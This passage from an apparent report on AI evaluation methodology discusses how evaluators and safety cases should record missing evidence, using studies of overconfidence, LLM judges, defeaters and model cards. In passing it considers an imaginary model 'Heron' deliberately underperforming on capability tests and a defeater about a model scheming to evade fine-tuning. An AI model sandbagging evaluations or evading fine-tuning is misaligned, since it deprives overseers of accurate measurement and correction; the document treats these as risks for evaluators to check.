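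Listing unknowns probably reduced overconfidence in Study 2 by less than the 8.0-point difference between the groups. Only 4.3 of those points came from lower confidence. The other 3.7 came from more correct answers, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted that listing unknowns would not change anyone's answers. In Study 3, confidence fell by 5.0 points and accuracy barely changed. A reduction in overconfidence of four or five points is a reasonable guess for both studies.

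It is also unclear whether listing unknowns reduces overconfidence more than considering the alternative does. In Study 2, the two groups ended up with similar overconfidence (15.5 and 17.2 points). In Study 3, listing unknowns cut overconfidence by 4.7 points and considering the alternative cut it by 1.1, but the difference between those reductions was not significant (p = .16). The comparison also matters because everyone in Study 3 answered the unprompted questions first. Practice or tiredness could therefore explain some of the improvement, and the group that considered the alternative is the only check on that. There is better evidence that listing unknowns lowers confidence more than considering the alternative does (p = .01 in Study 3), but lower confidence isn't the same as better calibration.

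AI evaluation also differs from trivia in where doubt should move an estimate, which could matter a good deal. Walters and colleagues expect people who notice unknowns to move towards an even split between the possible answers, which is 50% when there are two. That is sensible for trivia, since a person who knows nothing will be right half the time, but an even split is rarely a suitable default for AI evaluators. Doubts about Heron's test should move the estimate back towards the starting figure of 20%, not towards 50%. An evaluator who listed five gaps and raised the estimate to 40% out of general unease would be less confident that Heron was safe but worse calibrated.

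Nobody appears to have published a replication of these studies, or a field test of the prompt in a working organisation.

### Arguing against the chosen answer

Listing reasons for and against an answer has been studied for longer than listing unknowns. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people settle on an answer and then rely mostly on evidence that supports it. In their first experiment, people wrote down every reason they could find for and against each of two answers before choosing one. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, partly because they got more answers right.

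In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one or two reasons. Writing a reason for the answer had no effect, presumably because people had already thought of it. Writing a reason against it improved a standard measure of calibration, although the fall in average overconfidence, from 7.4 to 5.2 points, was not significant. People found it hard to argue against their own answers. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 participants asked for opposing reasons because they had written only or mostly supporting ones.

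A third group wrote one reason for and one against, and showed no reliable improvement. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the reason against often merely qualified the reason for. Many evaluation reports similarly follow a finding with a caveat about it. If the same thing happens there, an evaluator may feel balanced after writing a caveat without having considered any serious reason why the conclusion might be wrong.

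The same paper comes closest to testing whether unknowns should be listed before the verdict. Koriat and colleagues asked another 44 people to write one reason for each answer before choosing, and again found no improvement. They concluded that the order made no appreciable difference. This is only weak evidence against the rule. Writing one reason on each side had not helped when it came after the choice, so there was little benefit for a change of order to increase. The participants listed reasons rather than unknowns, and they could have chosen privately before they wrote. In both versions, participants wrote their reasons before stating their confidence. No study seems to have compared listing unknowns before stating confidence with listing them afterwards.

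Evaluators can use both techniques. Considering the alternative sometimes leads people to a better answer. In Study 2, it raised the share of correct answers by 6.6 points compared with no prompt. Walters and colleagues suggest that it may also persuade other people better, because a concrete rival explanation is more compelling than the complaint that someone lacks information. Listing unknowns is more useful when there is no obvious rival, such as when an evaluator must estimate how many of 40 tasks a better-elicited Heron would solve. Combining the two might work better than either alone, but the researchers did not test this.

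### Why missing information is easy to overlook

Psychologists call the failure to notice missing information omission neglect, and they have studied it mostly in shoppers. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, gave 98 business students a short description of three good features of a car. The students then divided 100 percentage points among features according to how much each mattered in judging a car. Half had a list of only those three features plus a line for "all other attributes", while the others had nine features and the same line.

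The three features received 34.7% of the weight on the long list and 80.8% on the short one, though they should have received about the same on either. The students with the short list also liked the car more, rating it 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 0.31 for the students with the long list.

Those students had a line for everything that was not on the list, and they gave it less than a fifth of the weight. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people estimated how often various faults stop a car from starting. When the researchers removed half of the faults from the list, people mostly spread the missing probability over the remaining faults and moved too little of it to "all other problems". A gap declaration is also a list, so its readers may give too little weight to whatever it leaves out. Ending an evaluation with "other limitations may apply"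 will probably help as little as the students' extra line did.

The car experiment supports checklists better than it supports introspection, because the researchers gave the students with the long list the missing features instead of asking them to think of them. But the experiment did not show that the long list improved calibration. The car had no correct rating to compare with the students' opinions, and their confidence in those opinions was slightly but not significantly lower with the long list.

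Expertise seems to reduce the problem. In another of these experiments, 171 students read about four features of a bicycle and then named the features that mattered most in judging one. Students who knew little about bicycles named, on average, 2.3 of the features they had just read about and 1.0 from a similar set they had not seen. The most knowledgeable students named 2.2 and 1.8. That difference was not significant, but there were only 18 students in this group. Experienced AI evaluators may likewise need less prompting to list gaps.

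People also cannot rely on feeling poorly informed when evidence is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people online whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. Some read the arguments on both sides, while others read only those for merging or only those against. People who had read one side considered their information just as adequate as people who had read both did. They were also more confident in their recommendations (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), though the researchers had not specified that comparison in advance.

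Some of the people with one-sided information then read the other half. Their confidence fell to 67, and overall they recommended merging about as often as the people who had read everything from the start, although the researchers had expected them to stick to their first opinions. This is encouraging for evaluators who manage to fill a gap. But evaluators who see only the results a developer has chosen to show them may feel no less informed than someone with full access.

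### The trouble with long lists

Listing ten unknowns may help less than listing two. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found this pattern with a related technique. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as inevitable once you know it. In one experiment, 79 students read about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result gave the two sides roughly even chances. Students who were told who won, then asked what they would have expected without knowing, put the winner's chances at 58%.

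Other students also had to list ways the losing side could have won. Those asked for two put the winner's chances at 54%, not significantly different from 58%, while those asked for ten put them at 68%. Thinking of more alternatives made the actual result seem more inevitable.

Sanna and colleagues attribute this to effort. The students asked for ten ways came up with fewer than nine on average and found the task hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few existed. Students who found the task harder also rated the actual result as more likely. Similarly, an evaluator told to list ten gaps in the Heron evaluation might struggle after the sixth and conclude that the evidence is nearly complete.

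The comparison is loose, because these students listed alternative outcomes of a past event rather than unknowns that bear on a present judgment. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a follow-up that used a football game and the 2000 US presidential election, suggests that listing unknowns might be safer. Listing 12 alternatives increased hindsight bias, but the trend reversed when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. An evaluator who can't think of more gaps is safer concluding that they know too little about network intrusion than that they have found every gap.

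Walters and colleagues always asked for two unknowns, so their results don't show whether long lists improve calibration. Evaluators often need a long list as a record, but they can begin with the two or three gaps most likely to change the verdict and add the rest later. Requiring a minimum number of entries would be a mistake because it would make people strain for the last few and encourage boilerplate.

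### Language models as judges

Language models now do much of the grading in AI evaluation, and testing them on missing evidence is far cheaper than testing people. How reliably a model detects missing evidence depends heavily on the task. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave models 300 claims to check but replaced the relevant evidence with material about other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300, and one with 27 billion did so on 21, so both usually detected that the evidence was missing. Most of those verdicts were correct, probably because the models had learned something about the claims in training. That would be a problem for an evaluator who wanted to know whether the supplied evidence was good enough.

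OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did much worse on legal questions. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), it had to choose the correct holding (the rule a court case established) or abstain if none of the options was right. When no option was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those choices averaged 91%. Making models larger or training them to reason has not reliably solved the problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger Llama models were no better at declining to answer unanswerable questions. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), reasoning training has reduced models' ability to abstain by 24% on average, even though it makes them more accurate on reasoning tests.

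An obvious remedy is to ask the model to name what is missing or unresolved. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) added a short instruction telling AI agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name any unresolved conflicts. The agents scored higher on a measure of humility, but their accuracy did not consistently improve. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts, including a similar one called a premortem, in which the forecaster imagines that a prediction has failed and asks why. The premortem made no significant difference to accuracy. Neither result rules out better calibration, since a model can become more realistic about its answers without improving them, but neither gives the technique much support.

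The most telling evidence comes from *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which studied AI judges that could return a mixed verdict when the evidence pointed both ways. Each judge listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. In most of the cases where a judge wrongly gave a one-sided verdict, it had already listed the evidence on the other side, so the list was accurate enough but did not affect the verdict. This pattern was less common in two models with publicly available weights. Human evaluators could make the same mistake, which is another reason to require them to state how each gap affects the conclusion.

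Studies of prompts like these also have to judge whether an answer is overconfident, and they often use another language model as the judge. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) examined medical models instructed to check whether they had enough information. The improvement in safety depended on which judge was used, and the loss of helpfulness varied by model.

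A judge that is allowed to abstain is more accurate on the cases it does decide. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a language model predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different customers two versions of something to see which does better. The researchers polled the model repeatedly and measured its agreement with the real results on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.14 when it had to answer every time and 0.29 when it answered only if the votes were sufficiently one-sided, which happened in 49% of cases. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and 0.29 is still weak agreement.

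Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm it does to have no verdict. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong verdict and *c* to an abstention, and defines the expected loss as the probability of a wrong verdict plus *c* times the probability of an abstention. When the researchers removed the randomness from the answers of one model, Qwen, wrong verdicts fell by 12.8 percentage points and abstentions rose by 14.7. On those estimates, the change is worthwhile if an abstention does less than 87% as much harm as a wrong verdict. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the researchers could be confident of a benefit only if it does less than about 17% as much. Abstentions do much less harm when an evaluator can send the undecided cases to a human expert than when the evaluator must decide every case by a deadline.

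A model may abstain even when it knows the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that abstention depended on the format of the question. When "unknown" was an available answer, models chose it for 34.5% of true-or-false questions but for no more than 7.4% of questions with four options. Without that option, the models correctly answered between 52.5% and 83.4% of the true-or-false questions they had abstained on, where guessing would give 50%. Some abstentions that an evaluator counts as gaps in knowledge may therefore result from the question format.

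*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) comes closest to good practice for handling missing evidence. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web for more evidence, and it abstains only if it is still uncertain afterwards. The researchers choose the uncertainty cut-off using cases with known answers. They can then guarantee, with a stated level of confidence, that the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to choose the cut-off. This condition is reasonable for grading factual answers, but much harder to meet when judging whether a model like Heron is dangerous.

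AI systems may also report gaps that do not exist. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes ARGUS, an AI auditor that checks whether research papers justify their assumptions. ARGUS declined to rate 22 of 55 points in five papers, but two human readers both found relevant evidence in the papers for 19 of those 22. On the 33 points it rated, ARGUS was harsher than the humans 25 times and never more lenient, largely because it treated a failed search as a sign of high risk. Anyone who uses a model to draft a gap declaration should check that the evidence is missing from the record and not just from the model's search results.

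### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have tested whether listing unknowns makes human evaluators of AI systems better calibrated. There is little sign that organisations check these evaluators' calibration in any other way. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) places calibration among the most neglected properties of evidence in AI governance.

The trivia results may not carry over to AI evaluation, because the tasks are so different. A trivia question takes a minute or two and has a known answer, whereas an evaluation can take weeks, usually involves several people, and may reach a verdict that nobody can ever confirm. Participants in the trivia studies listed unknowns for themselves, but an evaluator writes for a developer, a regulator or the public, and may choose entries based on how they will look. Participants in Study 2 could also earn money by being accurate, while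 an evaluator whose next contract depends on the developer has some reason to be reassuring. A prompt to list unknowns may do little for an evaluator who would rather not be accurate, even if it helps people who are trying to be.

A direct test would not be very hard to arrange. Developers and testing institutes have old capability evaluations where later work settled the question, for instance by showing whether better elicitation raised a model's score past a danger threshold. Researchers could give experienced evaluators the original reports without the later results and ask for the probability that the score would pass the threshold. One group would list gaps before answering, another would answer first and then list gaps before giving a final figure, and a third would list none. Half of each group could be told that the developer was their client. The main difficulty would be finding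 enough cases, since three or four are too few to measure calibration.

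## Open doubts in safety cases

The people in the trivia studies listed their unknowns next to an answer and then adjusted a single number. An evaluator with a safety case can be more precise by attaching each doubt to the claim it threatens and tracing its effect up to the main conclusion. Safety engineers developed ways to do this for machines such as drones and particle accelerators, and researchers have recently tried them on AI.

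### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most safety cases are structured as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for example that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Arguments break it into narrower claims, and evidence such as test results supports the claims at the bottom.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through an invented branch of such a tree. The developer claims it can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support this: monitoring detects every new attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the developer switches the model off within another one. These add up to seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so the branch also needs a side-claim that there are no delays. Side-claims are easy to leave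 out and are often the weakest part of an argument.

A gap can appear at the bottom of the tree, where evidence is missing, for instance because nobody has rehearsed the shutdown. It can also appear higher up, where the evidence exists but does not fully support the claim. In the imaginary Heron evaluation, nobody disputes that the release version solved 5 of the 40 intrusion tasks, but that score is not enough to show that Heron cannot break into a corporate network.

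### Deficits, defeaters and residual doubts

Safety engineers use the term assurance deficit for any missing knowledge that prevents full confidence in a safety case. A gap is an assurance deficit that consists of missing evidence.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types of defeater, or reason to doubt a part of the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that a second team watched Heron break into a network. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example because the grading model may have marked correct solutions as failures. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. Heron's refusals are of this type, because the score of 5 is accurate but may not show that Heron lacks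 the ability.

A residual doubt is an unrefuted defeater that someone has knowingly accepted, with a written reason why the risk is tolerable.

The assurance deficit for Heron is that nobody knows how it would score without its refusal training. The defeater is the statement that its low score may come from refusals. That defeater becomes a residual doubt only if someone decides that Heron's safety case is good enough despite it and explains why. A deficit can exist without anyone noticing it, but a defeater exists only once someone has thought of it, and a residual doubt also requires someone to have decided to accept it.

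### Arguing each doubt out

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method for building safety cases that includes a systematic search for defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the detailed rules and illustrates them with the example of an electrician who has just installed a light.

The electrician's case is that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. It includes a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. A reviewer who is uneasy about any part of the case attaches a doubt to that part, which can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The affected claim immediately changes from true to "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree.

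Next, somebody investigates the doubt and either dismisses it as unwarranted or turns it into a specific defeater with its own small argument. Here the reviewer objects that the light may work today but fail next week, because the bulb, the switch or the wiring could wear out.

The electrician can then try to refute the defeater. The bulb is a long-life LED, which answers one part of the objection, but the electrician has no answer for the switch or the wiring. The defeater is therefore unrefuted, and the claim that the light works remains unsupported. If the electrician had answered all three parts, the claim would have been supported again, and the defeater could have stayed in the file as a note for anyone who later had the same worry.

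If the investigation sustains a defeater, meaning that the objection is correct, the team can change the case and perhaps the system too. The electrician might rewrite the main claim to specify how long the light should last, then collect evidence for that. Otherwise, the team must accept the flaw as a residual doubt, which the rules allow only if the risk is small enough. The case is complete, or "closed", when the team has refuted or accepted every defeater and every claim has support.

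A sustained defeater normally leaves a claim unsupported but does not prove it false. For example, proof that Heron's refusals lowered its score would not show that Heron can break into a network.

Assurance 2.0 comes close to requiring a gap declaration, but only for evidence that somebody has thought of. The software that supports the method treats a claim as unsupported until its planned evidence arrives. But it also counts every step in the argument as sound until someone attaches a defeater (a recorded doubt). A safety case for Heron therefore looks complete if nobody planned a test of Heron without refusal training or raised a doubt about the missing test.

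When a team accepts a defeater as a residual doubt, the software treats it as false, as if the team had refuted it, and the top claim can become true again. Someone who sees only the top claim can't tell whether the team refuted ten defeaters or merely accepted them. Small doubts also add up. Ten doubts that each have a 0.5% chance of overturning the conclusion add at most 5% to the chance that it is wrong, but a hundred could add 50%. Any report of the verdict should include the list of residual doubts.

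### Which doubts to tackle first

Barrett, Fox and colleagues consider two defeaters to the seven-day claim. The first is that novel cyberattacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, so the developer may not detect a new one within a day. The second is that managers under pressure to keep the model online may ignore the shutdown procedure.

When a safety case has many defeaters, Barrett and colleagues would start with any that attack the case's reasoning, then take those that would force the widest changes, since a late redesign can waste earlier work. They rank the rest by a score. With equal weights, the score is the sum of the probability that the defeater is right and the confidence in the main claim that would be gained by refuting it, divided by the effort needed to investigate it.

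To calculate the impact, they invent a confidence level for each of the branch's seven components and multiply the levels, which gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim.

| | Attacks go unnoticed | Managers ignore the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the defeater is right | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in the seven-day claim if refuted | 25% | 20% |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
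| Priority score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The ranking is sensible here, but impact is so much smaller than probability that it hardly affects the result. A defeater with a probability of 0.75, an effort of 0.6 and no impact would score 1.25, and the team would investigate it before the one about the managers. The researchers notice the difference in scale and recommend testing other weights. Multiplying probability by impact would be a simpler remedy, because a defeater with no impact would then score zero.

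The confidence levels are more discouraging, because the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, which is one small branch of a much larger case. Few people who build safety cases seem to trust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. The figures are probably more useful for comparing doubts within a case than for deciding whether to release a model.

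The same example shows that some doubts are very hard to accept honestly. To treat slow detection as a residual doubt, the developer must estimate the risk from a new kind of attack that escapes notice for more than a day, but nobody can say much about how likely an unimagined attack is or how much damage it would do. Barrett and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack whatever form it takes. Until somebody makes the argument for resilience, the doubt should stay open, because the developer has no basis for calling the risk tolerable.

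### Doubts about one's own understanding

The person who decides on release may not understand the safety case, particularly if an AI system wrote much of it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers keep a register of what they do not understand. For each item, they would record how well they understand it and whether their decision depends on understanding it.

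If an executive doesn't know how an evaluation works internally but needs only its result, the register would record this as harmless ignorance. But if the decision depends on an assumption the executive only partly understands, the executive can learn more, rely on someone who does understand it and say why that person deserves trust, or decline to decide. This is very close to a gap declaration, except that the decision-maker is missing understanding rather than evidence.

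The proposal also recommends that a decision-maker who feels vaguely uneasy about a case look for awkward facts that somebody has played down, or for doubts that appear in one part of the case but are ignored in its conclusion. If the search doesn't resolve the unease, the unease itself is treated as a defeater.

The second judgment is the weak point, because it is hard to tell whether a decision depends on something you do not understand. An executive who reads that Heron solved 5 of 40 tasks may not realise that the other 35 include refusals, and may therefore see no reason to learn how the scoring works. A technical reviewer should probably check that column. The researchers tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

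### A Defeater Card for Heron

A one-line defeater often has too little detail for a later reviewer to use. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that some published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They identified 16 criteria for good documentation from a review of 46 papers and designed a standard card to meet them. The card starts with reference details, followed by sections headed what, why, who, when, where and how, and has a space for comments.

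Here is a card for the doubt about Heron's refusals:

| Section and field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference details: ID, tag, type, version, date, status | HERON-03; refusals; evidence validity; version 1.0; 4 March; open |
| What: affected claim | "Heron cannot break into a corporate network without expert help." |
| What: description | Heron refused 14 of 40 intrusion tasks, and the scoring counted each refusal as a failure. |
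| What: source | An evaluator read the transcripts of the failed tasks. |
| Why: rationale | A refusal does not show that Heron lacks the skill. |
| Why: underlying assumptions | An attacker could get round the refusal training. |
| Why: severity | High. If Heron can solve all 14, its score rises from 5 to 19, and the limit is 10. |
| Who: people and tools | Two network security specialists, neither with experience of refusal training. No automated search. |
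| When: trigger, frequency, phase | An attacker removes or bypasses the refusals; 14 of 40 tasks affected; testing before release. |
| Where: component and context | Refusal training; intrusion tasks on the release version. |
| How: monitoring and mitigation | Run the tasks on a version without refusal training. Watch for reports of users bypassing refusals. |
| How: reliability and validity | Removing the training could damage other skills, so a low score would need checking. |
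| How: limitations | The developer will not let that version leave its own computers. |
| How: residual risks | Heron might still underperform on purpose. |
| Comments | The developer thinks most of the 14 tasks are too hard for Heron. The evaluators disagree about four of them. |

The additions about people and triggers are probably the most useful. A reader can see that nobody on the team knew much about refusal training, and so has a reason to ask someone who does. The trigger sets when the developer should look at the card again, even if the developer has accepted the doubt in the meantime.

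A detailed card also makes it harder to mistake a partial fix for a full one. One published example concerns a drone that may miss nearby aircraft when its sensors disagree, for instance because of radar clutter. The listed mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun. This may well help with glare, but it doesn't address radar clutter, so the card is rightly marked "open".

A Defeater Card has no separate field for missing evidence or for who could supply it, so a team can declare a gap but does not have to. Heron's card splits this information between mitigation and limitations, and a less careful author could leave it out. The designers of Defeater Cards have published cards for several systems but have not yet tested whether other people find them helpful. They warn that a team could still fill in cards for trivial doubts and omit the serious ones.

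### Where to look for defeaters

A list of common faults can give reviewers a place to start. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted defeaters from six safety arguments into seven categories. One covers faulty logic, such as arguing that a battery is healthy because it has never failed. Another covers changes in a system's surroundings, including human error and bad weather. A third covers weak evidence, such as tests of a drone in steady wind but not in turbulence.

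Most of this applies easily to AI. The argument about the battery has the same form as the claim that Heron is harmless because nobody has seen it do harm. But the taxonomy is based on a small number of cases, and many of its examples involve drones. Reviewers who rely on it could miss faults specific to language models, such as Heron's refusals.

Language models can also search for defeaters. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked it to find every defeater, with no other information about the system. They compared its answers with human analysts' lists for two safety cases. One case covered the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and had 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other covered a drone's battery and had 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

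In each case, the model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that the human analysts had found and partly identified more than a third. It missed fewer than 15%, or 17 in all. It also found five plausible problems with the drone that the analysts had overlooked, including the need to dodge repeated interference, such as the bird attacks that drones sometimes face.

The model was worst at questioning hidden assumptions. One claim about the collider depended on monitoring a 10 MHz signal, and the human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor. The model did not raise this doubt. This weakness is worrying for AI evaluation, where the critical assumption is often that the model being tested tried its best. The researchers also found some suggestions redundant or far-fetched but did not say how many, so it is unclear how much sorting an analyst would have to do.

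GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence of how many defeaters a current model would miss. More recently, Barrett, Fox and colleagues had 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini with assigned job titles, estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters to a cyber safety case was right. The estimates for seven were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that a model schemes and evades fine-tuning, was 19%.

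The estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the process, but copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. That is encouraging, but the defeaters are much vaguer than forecasting questions. One is "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", and it isn't clear what would show that to be false.

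### When open doubts deserve more trust

Whether a safety case with twelve open doubts is worse than one with none depends mostly on how hard people looked for doubts in each. Suppose three teams write safety cases for similar models, and each first draft contains ten serious flaws.

| Team | Flaws found | Resolved | Left open | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not look | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
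| Looked hard, ran out of time | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Looked hard and finished | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The third team's case deserves the most trust, followed by the second team's, which has three open doubts, and then the first team's, which has none. A reader cannot tell from the number of open doubts alone whether a team has resolved its doubts or never started looking for them.

The obvious remedy is to publish the refuted defeaters too. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a compact way to do this, a score that gives the number of defeaters resolved out of the total identified. The third team would score 9 out of 9 and the first 0 out of 0. But a team that resolved three easy defeaters and then stopped looking would score 3 out of 3, which looks as good as 9 out of 9. The score also counts a trivial defeater the same as a fatal one. Knowing who searched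 for defeaters, and whether they wanted to find any, is more informative than the score.

Developers who write their own safety cases have an obvious reason to leave out open doubts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend internal challengers who did not build the case, followed by outside reviewers, and compare the arrangement to prosecution and defence in a trial. They mention an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said the reviewers found it partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

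Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should make anyone more confident than they were at the start. The earlier calculation for Heron suggests that it should only if the original estimate already allowed for the defeater. An evaluator who had overlooked poor elicitation would, on learning that elicitation was good, only return to the original estimate of 2.6%. One who had allowed for poor elicitation from the beginning would start at 8.4%, and the same finding would lower that estimate.

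This is also why numerical confidence is a poor way to compare different teams' work. If a team multiplies its confidence in each claim, as in the seven-day example, each additional uncertain claim lowers the overall figure. A thorough team therefore tends to get a lower figure than a careless one simply because it wrote down more claims.

Readers can trust a safety case without trusting the model it describes. The second team's readers have good reason to believe its account of what it knows, but if one of its three open doubts could reverse the conclusion, the developer should not release the model just because the team was honest. Many open doubts are reassuring only when the team has searched hard and the doubts, alone or combined, are too small to change the decision.

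### Whether a search can ever be complete

Critics can fairly object that nobody can prove they have found every defeater. Closing a safety case then looks arbitrary, because the team stops when it can't think of any more defeaters, even though the case may still have flaws.

In principle, Assurance 2.0 requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no new information would change the conclusion. Rushby, who defends the method, concedes in *Indefeasible Assurance* that knowing this would take omniscience, and offers a more realistic test: the people responsible cannot imagine any such information. On this view, a closed case is well justified but may still be wrong.

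People with less imagination pass Rushby's test more easily, so the test needs a condition on who does the imagining. It works much better if those people include outside specialists who have tried to break the argument.

Evaluators can also estimate how many defeaters they have missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Two reviewers search the same safety case independently. If one finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is missing. If only 2 are on both lists, the estimated total rises to 60, of which the reviewers have found 20 and missed about 40.

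The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every defeater is equally easy to find, but neither is quite true. Both reviewers will tend to spot the obvious problems, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. Two people with the same training may also miss the same problems, which the overlap would not reveal. The result is best read as a rough minimum. It would still take little more than a second reviewer's time, and a minimum of 40 missing defeaters would be a strong reason not to close the case.

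Adding a permanent doubt that "something may be missing" doesn't help. If such a doubt kept a case open, no case could ever close, and if every team accepted it as a residual doubt, readers would learn nothing from it. The electrician's case was better because it stated that the bulb, the switch and the wiring were the only things to check. This gave a reviewer a specific claim to challenge, and the reviewer found that it didn't cover the future. Heron's evaluators could similarly state that refusals, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only ways a dangerous model could have scored 5 out of 40. Someone may well think of a fourth, perhaps that the testing software cut Heron off before it had finished.

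## Missing information in model cards and system cards

Few outsiders read a developer's safety case, but anyone can read a published model card or system card. The original design for model cards included several places for developers to state that evidence was missing. Many developers leave these blank, so readers can't tell whether the developer skipped a test, withheld the result or found nothing wrong.

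### The original proposal

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page document. Its nine sections cover the model's basic details, intended uses, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They mainly wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one group.

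Three of the sections have a place to report missing information. Under factors, the developer lists what is likely to affect performance and what it tested, and explains any differences. For example, a face detector may work less well on dark skin, but the developer may have no test photos labelled by skin type. Under ethical considerations, a developer who considered a harm but could not estimate it should say so. Under caveats, the developer lists any groups absent from the test data and describes what an ideal test set would contain.

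The paper includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles. It lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that could matter, but gives results only for gender and age, because no public set of smiling photos had labels for the others. It adds that race and skin type are a known source of uneven errors, and that an ideal test set would include labels for skin type, camera and lighting.

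A reader learns from the card what is missing, why, and what would supply it, which is most of what a gap declaration needs. But the card does not connect the gap to any claim. For example, one intended use is describing photos to blind people, and a developer of such an app cannot tell from the card whether to wait for results on darker skin.

Model cards also come too late to serve as a gap declaration, which should precede the assessment. Mitchell and colleagues meant a card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks. They also described their list of sections as adaptable and incomplete, and acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. Their design allows developers to declare gaps but does not require it.

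### What an empty field means

AllenNLP's *model_card*, a template for users of a language-processing software library, turns the proposal into a set of fields. Its instructions tell developers to leave a field empty if they cannot infer the information, rather than fill it in for the sake of it. This is sensible advice for avoiding filler, but it means that a field could be empty for several reasons.

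Suppose the card for the imaginary Heron model has a field for its score on the intrusion tasks without refusal training. The developer could fill it in several ways:

| Entry | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Very little. The developer may have forgotten the test, skipped it or disliked the result. |
| "Not applicable" | The developer thinks the test is irrelevant, and a reader can dispute that. |
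| "Not tested" | The developer has no result, so any claim that depends on one is unsupported. |
| "Tested, result withheld" | The evidence exists, and the developer could show it to an outside reviewer. |
| "Tested, no dangerous ability found" | It depends on how hard the testers tried. |

Readers probably treat the empty field too generously, as many people did with silent senders in the disclosure experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin.

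A system can fail every attempt at a test and still be capable of passing it. OpenAI once gave its ChatGPT agent 16 attempts at a simulated network attack, and it failed every time. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave the same agent 30 attempts, and it succeeded once. If the agent's true success rate is 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row. The original result was accurate, but it was weak evidence that the agent couldn't carry out the attack. A system can also fail a test because it refuses to answer. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every prompt in some of the outside biology tests that OpenAI quotes.

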